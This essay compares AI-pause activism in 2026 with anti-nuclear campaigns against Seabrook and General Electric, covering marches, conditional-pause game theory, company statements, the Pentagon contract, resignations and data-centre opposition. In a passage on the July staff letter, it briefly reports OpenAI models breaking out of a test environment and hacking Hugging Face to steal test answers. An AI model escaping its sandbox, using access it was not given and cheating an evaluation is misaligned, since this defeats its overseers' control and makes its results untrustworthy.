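The campaigners changed both their wording and their targets over the following year.

| Date | Addressed to | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hassabis | Say that Google DeepMind would halt if all other major companies in the West and China did |
| March 2026 | Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk | Commit to pausing if every other major company does |
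| July 2026 | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Commit to stop developing more powerful models if every other major company, and China, does |
| September 2026 | San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors | Declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and other AI companies | Ban AI that designs its own successors |

The first three demands are versions of the conditional pause. They are meant to answer the usual objection to stopping, that less careful rivals would race ahead.

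Suppose there are two companies, and each outcome gets a score for how much one of them likes it. The scores are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

The company scores higher by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and score 1, although each would score 3 if both paused.

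A conditional promise rules out the outcomes in which only one company stops. If both companies make the promise, both pause and score 3. If either refuses, both continue and score 1, as they would have without the promise. So a company that prefers a joint pause to a race can't lose by promising, but one confident of winning the race safely might prefer to race.

The temptation comes back once the pause begins, because a company that secretly carries on scores 4 instead of 3. Suppose the rival catches it with probability *d* and resumes the race, leaving both with 1:

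value of cheating = 4 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d*

Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above one third. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, that chance would have to be above 78 per cent, so a more valuable lead requires better inspection.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says inspection would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and the equipment has many other uses. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that countries can verify such agreements, but adds that building the verification system and the trust took decades. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think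 tank, calls Anthropic's idea "an extremely complex process of AI arms control."

None of this prevents a chief executive from making the promise now, since verification matters only when the promise has to be kept. But the promise may never have any effect. If ten companies had to join and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of all ten joining would be only about 35 per cent. Critics have argued that the companies would never all agree unless the US government told them to, and that campaigners should therefore ask the companies to lobby the government to do so.

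China is the most important possible holdout. Hassabis estimated at Davos that the best Chinese companies might be only six months behind. If they kept up their pace, American companies that stopped would lose their lead in six months, and those that halved their speed would lose it in a year. Trazzi's letter dealt with this by naming China. The March demand covered every major company in the world, which would include Chinese ones, but it did not specify which companies counted as major.

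Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to limit what they produce may be breaking it. Amodei has asked the US government for waivers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies would then write the rules for everyone else. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. The campaigners' demand partly avoids this problem, at least until the pause has to start, because a chief executive can promise to pause without signing an agreement.

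### The marches of March and July 2026

On Saturday 21 March, Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's offices to OpenAI's and then to those of xAI, Musk's company. There were speeches at each stop and a celebration in Dolores Park at the end. The organisers' event page lists 189 people as having attended, but this figure counts registrations. It leaves out people who came without registering or used the separate anonymous sign-up, and may include people who registered but stayed at home.

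The second march, on Saturday 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Estimates of its size are vague:

- Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups, but he wrote that four days beforehand.
- Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put the crowd in the "low hundreds".
- Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, a photo report for the local news site Mission Local, gave no figure beyond the one in its headline.

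Any turnout from about 200 to 400 would fit all three. PauseAI's London march in February had drawn more than 300 people, so the movement could bring out a few hundred on either side of the Atlantic. By comparison, the legal rally at Seabrook in 1978 drew at least 18,000.

The July coalition was broader than the group that organised it. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Trazzi quoted, expected half the marchers to come from the circle of people worried about AI takeover and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". This made the crowd larger but risked blurring the message, so the organisers kept a single formal demand, whatever marchers had written on their signs.

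Both marches were legal and good-humoured, and the July one had a marching band. Like the Seabrook occupations, they took place at weekends, when there was less work to interrupt. The organisers weren't trying to interrupt work, so publicity was the only direct pressure. The marchers didn't get the promise they asked for on either occasion.

### What the companies said about pausing

Anthropic had once promised in writing more than the marchers were asking for. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, said that the company would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. That promise did not depend on what rivals did. According to Stop The AI Race, Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, five months after Reichstadter began his fast and a month before the first march.

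OpenAI also made a promise in its founding charter, to stop competing with another project that is closer to human-level AI if that project shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. OpenAI can therefore always decide that no rival qualifies.

Anthropic returned to the subject on 4 June 2026, in the essay that described the difficulties of verification. The company said that having a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development would be good for the world, and that its research institute would help build the necessary systems. If those systems existed and other leading developers verifiably slowed or stopped, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

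Anthropic wanted the option of a pause and did not ask anyone to use it yet, so Fortune (2026) overstated the company's position when it reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. Anthropic's sentence also falls short of the marchers' demand. The company expects to act but does not promise to, it might only slow down, and it would do neither until someone has built a verification system. Sloan thought the sentence still conveyed the spirit of the demand.

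Anthropic dropped its earlier promise, so a firmer one might not have lasted. Still, a promise gives outsiders grounds to object when a company breaks or withdraws it, as PauseAI did over Google's late report.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement that Amodei signed in late July, contains no request for any company to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Thinking Machines' chief scientist, John Schulman, also signed it. Schulman added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause".

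The statement came out 17 days after the July march, but a security breach was the more obvious trigger. Two OpenAI models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The breach alarmed people throughout the industry, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The same article reports that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. The company could still develop new models, but government pressure had caused a bigger interruption than any protester had.

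### The companies' change of tone in September

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 3,800 words arguing for slower development. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and then a general slowdown or pause. He also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. Altman wrote that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid.

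The essay did make one immediate commitment, that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, whether or not anyone else did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, cautioned that this would still be voluntary oversight under the companies' control until they settled and published the details (Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

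David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for rules that would favour them, or an election stunt. Stop the AI Race also wanted the companies to bind themselves, though it would have disagreed with Sacks about almost everything else.

By December Amodei had made a more specific proposal, that companies pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. If only American companies had to wait, two 90-day pauses would use up the six-month lead that Hassabis had estimated. A few days later Amodei said he would support a full pause only if it were global, verifiable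 and included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). Trazzi had asked Hassabis to say something very similar fifteen months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or action | A concession? |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis is open to a conditional pause | No, an expression of sympathy |
| February | Anthropic drops its earlier promise to pause | No, a move in the opposite direction |
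| June | Anthropic expects to slow or pause if others verifiably do | No, an expectation |
| September | Anthropic commits to admitting outside evaluators | Yes, but Stop the AI Race had demanded something else |
| December | Amodei supports a verifiable global freeze | No, unless Anthropic binds itself to join one |

Little evidence connects any of this to the protests. Anthropic's June essay came eleven weeks after the first march, but it doesn't mention protesters. Its argument is based on the company's own figures, including one that its AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it was adding to its systems. The essay's wording resembles the marchers', but that is weak evidence of their influence. Companies had long said that they could not stop alone, and any company that starts from that position and wants to sound cautious will end up saying it would stop if the others did.

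The September statements followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly warned of the danger. Berkowitz also points to the unpopularity of data centres, public fear of disaster, and legislators who wanted to look tough 51 days before the midterm elections. The marches may have contributed a little to that mood, but a few hundred marchers could hardly have created it, and the companies had much more to fear from Congress.

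### The day Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and others protested in New York. Coxon joined the San Francisco crowd, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

The main demand was now a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Unlike the conditional pause, the ban would let companies keep building more powerful models as long as people did enough of the work, and it did not depend on every rival agreeing. It was also harder to define, because Anthropic's AI already wrote most of the company's code, and someone would have to decide how much help from AI counts as AI building itself.

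By the afternoon the crowd had thinned and some members of Stop AI were blocking the front doors of the lobby. Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, and then lined up in front of the entrance. A police lieutenant said the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. As at the New York Stock Exchange in 1979, the protest did not disturb trading, and Pho (2026) wrote in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that the markets "roared".

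Anthropic had already given investors a warning much like the ones on the protesters' signs. Its prospectus stated that advanced AI systems could act on their own and, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People bought the shares after receiving this warning. Pho called it part of the selling point, and Anthropic does sell itself as the company that takes such dangers seriously. The warning was also a legal precaution, because a company that warns buyers of a danger is harder to sue over it later.

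### Whether shareholders could force a change

A public listing gives campaigners a new group to persuade. Investors could in principle sell their shares, vote against directors or propose resolutions, but each of these looks like a weak form of pressure on Anthropic for now.

The protest came too late to affect how much money Anthropic raised in the offering. A company going public normally sells its shares to the first investors at a price fixed before trading opens, so a fall later that day hurts those investors but doesn't reduce what the company receives. Campaigners who want to make capital more expensive would have to reach investors before a sale, as Seabrook's opponents did when they persuaded Massachusetts towns not to buy into the plant. They may get another chance with Anthropic, whose computing commitments are so large that it could need to raise more money.

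The protest's effect on the share price is hard to measure because Anthropic's shares had no earlier record for comparison. A fall of 0.3 per cent, roughly the average around earlier protests against companies, would have been about $3 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, but could easily be lost among the large swings common in new stocks. News about revenue, the cost of computing or the market as a whole is far more likely to explain any movement in the first weeks than a protest by 100 people on Howard Street.

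Anthropic's board structure complicates shareholder voting. In 2023 the company described a trust that would eventually choose most of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust was meant to keep shareholders from putting profit ahead of safety, but it also shields the board from shareholders who want a pause. Under this design, campaigners would do better to persuade a handful of trustees than to buy shares.

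Shareholder resolutions on AI risk would take time. Under rules the US securities regulator adopted in 2020, an investor must have held at least $25,000 of a company's shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, to put a proposal on the ballot. Under those rules, someone who bought shares on 19 November 2026 could not submit a proposal before November 2027. Most resolutions are only advisory, so the board could ignore a majority vote, though that would be embarrassing.

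Public shareholders might even make a pause less likely, because they generally buy shares hoping for growth. In September, Altman gave a similar reason for keeping OpenAI off the stock market for the rest of the year. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company.

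## General Electric and OpenAI: pressure through employees and customers

Anthropic's shareholders may have little say over the company, but its staff can resign and many of its customers can switch to a rival in minutes. General Electric (GE) faced pressure from both groups. It built reactors for electric utilities and also made nuclear weapons parts, light bulbs and hospital scanners. Three of its engineers left to join the antinuclear movement in 1976, and customers boycotted the company from 1986 to 1993. OpenAI faced similar pressure in early 2026, when customers and staff objected to a military contract. That autumn, employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned over the dangers of AI.

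### Three engineers leave General Electric

Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh were middle managers in GE's nuclear division in San Jose, California. Minor was responsible for designing many safety and control systems, Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed the equipment for containing radiation. In February 1976 they resigned together and called in the press. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, they planned to work full time for a measure on California's June ballot that would restrict new reactors.

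Minor (1976) told his manager in his resignation letter that reactors, the nuclear fuel cycle and waste storage were unsafe. "We cannot prevent major accidents or acts of sabotage," he wrote. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the previous March had shaken him, because he had thought GE built in more protection than anyone could need. All three men also disliked US plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and India's test of an atomic bomb had alarmed them.

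The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. A GE spokesman replied that they had never mentioned "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". Both statements could be true if the men had complained about particular equipment but not mentioned their wider fears.

On 18 February the GE engineers testified before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, along with an engineer who had just resigned from the NRC. The chairman, Senator John Pastore, had invited them, although Nader, in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, describes him as the Senate's leading booster of atomic power for two decades. The GE engineers said that so many defects had built up in the design, construction and operation of reactors that an accident was certain, and only the time and place were in doubt. The accident at Three Mile Island three years later made their forecast look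 more credible, though GE had not built that reactor.

After the hearings, the committee's staff sent written questions to the expert panel that advises the NRC on reactor safety, including whether there was any limit on the number or type of unresolved safety items. The panel's chairman sent its answers in April (Moeller (1976), in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*). This kept the subject before Congress but did not require GE or the regulator to do anything. California's voters rejected the ballot measure by about two to one, days after the state's legislature passed a milder law that bars new reactors until there is an approved way to dispose of their waste.

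The three engineers got a hearing and a great deal of publicity, but no known concession from GE. They were not responding to protests at GE's offices, and the first Seabrook occupation was still six months away. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that tried to instil a reverence for life in its members. Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes and discussions might have "sensitized" them to the hazards of nuclear plants.

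### A boycott aimed at hospital scanners

INFACT, a Boston campaign group, had already run a six-year boycott of Nestlé when it began boycotting GE in June 1986. It wanted GE to stop making nuclear weapons and to promote them less (Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*), but its demands did not cover GE's reactors.

The US government bought the weapons and was not going to join a boycott, so INFACT had to recruit GE's other customers, beginning with people who bought light bulbs and refrigerators. By January 1989 more than 270,000 of them had signed pledges, and INFACT estimated that over 3 million were taking part, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989). That estimate is more than ten times the number of pledges, and nobody can check how many people switched brands because of nuclear weapons. Corporate Accountability, as INFACT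 is now called, says that Safeway and Target began to stock other companies' bulbs.

Hospitals were a better target because a single scanner could cost millions of dollars and Catholic orders that supported the boycott had ties to hospitals. Kathryn Mulvey, then INFACT's director, explained in Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001) that the contrast between life-saving machines and nuclear weapons was also easy to see. GE's medical sales staff had to answer for the company's nuclear weapons business, which they had nothing to do with.

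INFACT's estimate of the lost medical sales has grown. The group claimed $50.5 million when the boycott ended in 1993. In 2001 Mulvey claimed at least $75 million, and Corporate Accountability now claims more than $100 million. INFACT could have learned of more lost sales after 1993, but a campaign group also has a reason to prefer the larger number.

The 1993 figure came from a list of 33 medical institutions whose purchases the boycott had "influenced", six of them unnamed. Diagnostic Imaging's *GE boycott ends, victory declared*, a trade report, accepts that some hospitals had publicly said they avoided GE because of the boycott, but calls any attempt to prove the economic effect "nebulous". GE's medical business had revenue of about $3.5 billion a year. Spread over seven years, INFACT's figure comes to:

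$50.5 million ÷ 7 = $7.2 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of medical revenue

Even $100 million would be only about 0.4 per cent.

GE seems to have taken the boycott more seriously than those percentages would justify. It publicly denied that the boycott had any effect and refused to meet INFACT. But according to Mulvey, GE's chief executive, Jack Welch, flew to Philadelphia by helicopter to talk to several religious orders about their support for the campaign. GE also prepared answers for everyone from its telephone operators to its sales staff, and INFACT calculated that its spending on image advertising rose by 400 per cent in four years. This is the campaigners' account, though they seem unlikely to have invented Welch's trip.

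### Why General Electric sold its weapons business

On 23 November 1992 GE announced that it would sell its aerospace division, which did the company's nuclear weapons work, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott when the sale closed the following April.

Welch explained the decision by saying that a GE business had to be first or second in its market or have a way of getting there. A GE spokesman added that the decision was related to the prospects of the defence industry (Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*). Those prospects were poor because the Cold War had ended, and one analyst expected defence spending to fall by 5 per cent in real terms within five years. He said that many companies were responding by either leaving the industry or buying up more of what was left, according to *Martin Marietta Buying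 GE Aerospace Unit*. GE had also sold large businesses before without pressure from a boycott. In 1987 it sold its consumer electronics business, which had annual sales of more than $3 billion.

Mulvey acknowledges that the market was shrinking but notes that analysts thought GE could have taken a growing share of it. That was a real option, since Martin Marietta chose it, and the sale surprised industry analysts. But the price was about 60 times the medical sales that INFACT said GE had lost in seven years, and GE would have kept only part of those sales as profit. Defence cuts and Welch's usual policy explain the sale well enough without the boycott, which at most made the division a little easier to give up.

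GE called the sale a "business decision." *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, Don't Bank on the Bomb's interview with a campaigner, presents this as support for INFACT's method, because a boycott is meant to change the business calculation. But a company that had never noticed the boycott would have described the sale the same way.

GE stopped making nuclear weapons, as the campaigners had asked. Burch celebrated this in a peace magazine article, *General Electric on parole* (1993), but noted that GE had not yet met two other key demands. The sale did not reduce the number of weapons, because another company took over the work. GE also received $1 billion of Martin Marietta's preferred shares and two seats on its board. It held preferred shares in Martin Marietta, and then in its successor, Lockheed Martin, until a $2.8 billion exchange in 1997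 (Los Angeles Times, *GE to Swap Preferred Stock for Lockheed Martin Units*).

### OpenAI's military contract and QuitGPT

In February 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over military use of its AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use". The talks failed on 27 February. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously used only for foreign companies. Within hours OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for classified work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

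A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT. Euronews (2026) reported that the campaign recommended Claude, Google's Gemini and several smaller services, and advised against Elon Musk's Grok. Unlike GE's hospital customers, ChatGPT users could leave without replacing any equipment.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| People taking part, early March | 1.5 million | How many cancelled, since the total includes sign-ups and social media posts |
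| Pledges, later count | 2.5 million | How many people kept them |
| Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app | Up 295 per cent | How many people usually uninstall it |
| App Store ranking | Claude overtook ChatGPT | How many of Claude's new users left ChatGPT |

The first two figures are QuitGPT's own. Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal* explains what the first figure includes, and the second appears in Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports the jump in uninstalls and says ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. Even if all 1.5 million participants had left, they would have been about 0.17 per cent of those users.

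Most people use ChatGPT free, however, so OpenAI's revenue depended on how many of those who left had been paying. Suppose all 1.5 million had paid $20 a month:

1,500,000 × $20 × 12 = $360 million a year

OpenAI's revenue was then running at about $25 billion a year, so this extreme case would have cost it 1.4 per cent. But the Pentagon contract was worth only $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If about 830,000 paying customers had stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost more revenue than the whole contract brought in. The true number of lost subscribers is unknown and was probably much smaller, but OpenAI could not have known in the first few days how many would leave. For GE, which had a $6 billion aerospace division to protect, the two amounts were never that close. Boycotts had no measurable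 effect on share prices in the study of 342 protests, and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in any case.

### What OpenAI changed in the contract

On 2 March, three days after making the deal, OpenAI announced extra terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes both these terms and the part of the original contract that the company had already published, so outsiders could compare them.

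| Subject | Original terms | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Covered by the ban on surveillance |
| Use by agencies such as the National Security Agency | Not mentioned | Needs a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Not allowed where law or policy requires human control | No change |

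The rule on bought data was a substantive change. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that under the original wording, the Pentagon could have used OpenAI's models to analyse records sold by data brokers, which show where people go, what they read online and how they spend their money. This use of bought data had also been a sticking point in Anthropic's talks.

It is unclear how much protection the new terms give. They prohibit only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, but US intelligence agencies have long collected Americans' messages while targeting foreigners and treated this as incidental. The ban also begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", so the government could argue that any lawful programme complies with it. Lawyers disagreed about how a court would read this, and outsiders could not settle the question without seeing the rest of the contract. The Intercept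 (2026) argued that OpenAI's explanations had only raised more questions. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on social media that the update dealt with the gap, but that the world "should not have to rely on trust in AI labs" (TechRadar).

The amendment was still a concession, because OpenAI had returned to the Pentagon to ask for terms it had not obtained the first time. OpenAI kept the contract and did not tighten the rule on weapons. Altman admitted that rushing the deal out on a Friday had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

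The Decoder attributes the change to criticism from employees and cancellations by customers. Both groups complained over the same weekend, so it is impossible to separate their effects. There are two hints that employees mattered. Altman wrote his explanation as an internal message to them before posting it publicly. In a leaked memo written when the deal was made, Dario Amodei said OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees". He was an angry competitor at the time, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

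The protest at OpenAI's headquarters can't have caused the amendment, because it took place on 3 March, a day later. About three dozen people came, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. They chanted against robot wars and chalked "Quit your job!" on the street, while people who appeared to be employees walked in and out without meeting their eyes. Several of the protesters had never used ChatGPT much because they already preferred Claude, so they had no business to withdraw. OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for further safeguards later that week, but by then far more people than attended the protest had been pressuring it for days.

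### What staff letters achieved

Employees had begun organising before OpenAI signed anything. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" by 27 February. They asked both companies to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. The number of signatures passed 450 within days and eventually reached nearly 1,000.

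Almost 400 of the letter's first 450 signatories worked at Google, and only around 50 at OpenAI (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The letter was therefore a stronger warning to Google than to OpenAI, which had just made the deal. OpenAI's leaders went ahead anyway, though the letter may have made them quicker to amend the terms, which they did three days later. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. She said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved "more deliberation than they got".

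Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018. Their objections helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, much as Martin Marietta took over GE's weapons business.

That victory seems to have been hard to repeat. By May 2026 about a thousand Google employees had signed another letter against military uses of the company's AI, but Google had a Pentagon deal anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that after Maven, Google closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to organise.

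The July 2026 letter on slowing AI development carried a different kind of weight because many of its signatories ran the research. *Pacing the Frontier* lists the chief scientists or research heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them. OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had broken out of security tests. They did so partly because staff were alarmed, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

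Pausing training was a concession, much closer to what the marchers wanted than any statement by a chief executive. But the pause was temporary, and the break-outs gave both companies enough reason to investigate even without the letter. On 28 August, within a month of the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

### Resignations over AI risk

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were caught in a race they justified by assuming any rival would be worse.

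Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time two senior people still at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more worried they were. In 1976 GE could answer its engineers by saying they had never raised any broad concern, but Anthropic could hardly say that when its head of alignment science was confirming the concern in public.

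*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, though the chief executives' calls for a slowdown contributed to the surge. Amodei's September essay appeared within a week of the resignation, but he may already have been working on it.

David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, followed on 3 October. He said in The Atlantic that he was leaving because the company's "culture is broken" (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it keeps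 strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Minor had helped design such layers for GE and resigned when a fire convinced him that they were not enough.

### Whether worried employees should stay

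Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued in *Bengio* (2026) that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also quoted Coxon on the fatalism of former colleagues, who had accepted the race and tried only to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

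Bengio was also recruiting, so he had somewhere in mind for the people who took his advice, though this doesn't make his argument wrong. He had founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that groups like it lacked time and people.

The case for staying is that these employees restrain the company from inside. Bengio concedes that they have far more information and resources than the public. Unlike outsiders, they can object to a launch before it happens. If they leave, the company may replace them with people who worry less.

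Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and 20 of them would refuse to approve a dangerous model. Those 20 are the most likely to answer a call like Bengio's. If they leave and the company hires 20 people like the other 80, it still has a full safety team, but nobody on it will refuse. If all 100 left at once, the company might have to delay its next model, or might release it with less testing. A small response to Bengio's call could therefore do more harm than no response or a complete one.

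Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company published about risk. That influence may have grown because safety researchers were leaving, or it may have prompted them to leave, so the departures don't show how losing staff affected the company.

A third option is to leave and keep checking the company from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Outside checking works only as long as companies let organisations like METR examine their models, and someone inside has to argue for giving them access. Coxon's resignation was more effective because Hubinger and Marks had stayed and could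 confirm what he said.

### Whether office protests moved any employee

No employee is known to have resigned because of a protest outside the office. Kalinowski left within a week of the crowd chanting "Quit your job!", but she cited the contract and how quickly OpenAI had agreed to it. Coxon wrote about the race between companies, Robinson about OpenAI's habits, and Benton about models that had hacked other companies. Coxon joined the protest outside Anthropic in November, two months after resigning.

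People do not always know what changed their minds, and employees who still hope to work in the industry have little reason to say that protesters influenced them. Protests might also make it easier for colleagues to talk about a danger they already worry about. A survey of people who have left AI companies could test this, but nobody seems to have done one.

Employees have shown little visible response to protests outside their offices. Most of the researchers who passed the London hunger strikers did not stop, and OpenAI's staff avoided eye contact with protesters in March. People who have explained why they changed their minds mostly cite an event in their own field, such as the Browns Ferry fire for Minor and the release of ChatGPT for Bengio. The closest thing to an example of campaigners winning over a company's engineers is still Bridenbaugh's remark about the Creative Initiative Foundation,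 whose classes and discussions did not involve protesting outside GE.

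## Data centres: AI's nearest equivalent to a reactor site

AI companies train their models in data centres, large buildings that can each use as much electricity as a city. Local residents, few of whom set out to stop AI, have helped to stop or delay dozens of these buildings. That is far more construction than the Seabrook occupiers prevented.

### What a data centre shares with Seabrook

A data centre, like a reactor, stays where it is built. The owner spends most of the money before earning anything, so delay is expensive. A data centre also usually needs approval from local officials whom the neighbours elect, which gives its opponents a stronger position than Seabrook's had. The town of Seabrook voted against its reactor and the company built it anyway, but a county can often keep a data centre out by refusing to rezone the land.

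The neighbours may also have to pay. Data centres often need new transmission lines and substations, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The local utility typically builds these and adds them to the assets on which it earns its regulated rate of return. Suppose it spends $1 billion, earns 10 per cent on the money and recovers the cost over 40 years. In the first year it collects:

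$100 million return + $25 million depreciation = $125 million

If the data centre pays all of this, other customers lose nothing and may gain if it also helps pay for the existing grid. If it pays half and the utility has a million other customers, each of them pays about $62 a year. If the data centre never opens, they each pay $125 a year for unneeded lines.

Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said the cost of such improvements falls on "the people, the consumers of the utility". New Hampshire's voters made a similar complaint about the CWIP charge, but they stood to receive Seabrook's electricity if the plant opened, while a data centre's neighbours have to share the existing supply with it.

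Unlike Seabrook's opponents, people who object to a data centre may not know which company they are opposing. A separate developer often builds the site and rents it out, and some local officials have signed agreements not to reveal the details. Even if residents win, they may only have defeated a property company that has no say in how AI is developed.

### Counting the blocked projects

Most published figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Data Center Watch had counted $156 billion worth for all of 2025, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

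| Period | Counted by | Projects | Value | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The second-quarter total was about half the first quarter's but still well above the 20 projects that, according to S&P Global, Data Center Watch counted in the same months of 2025.

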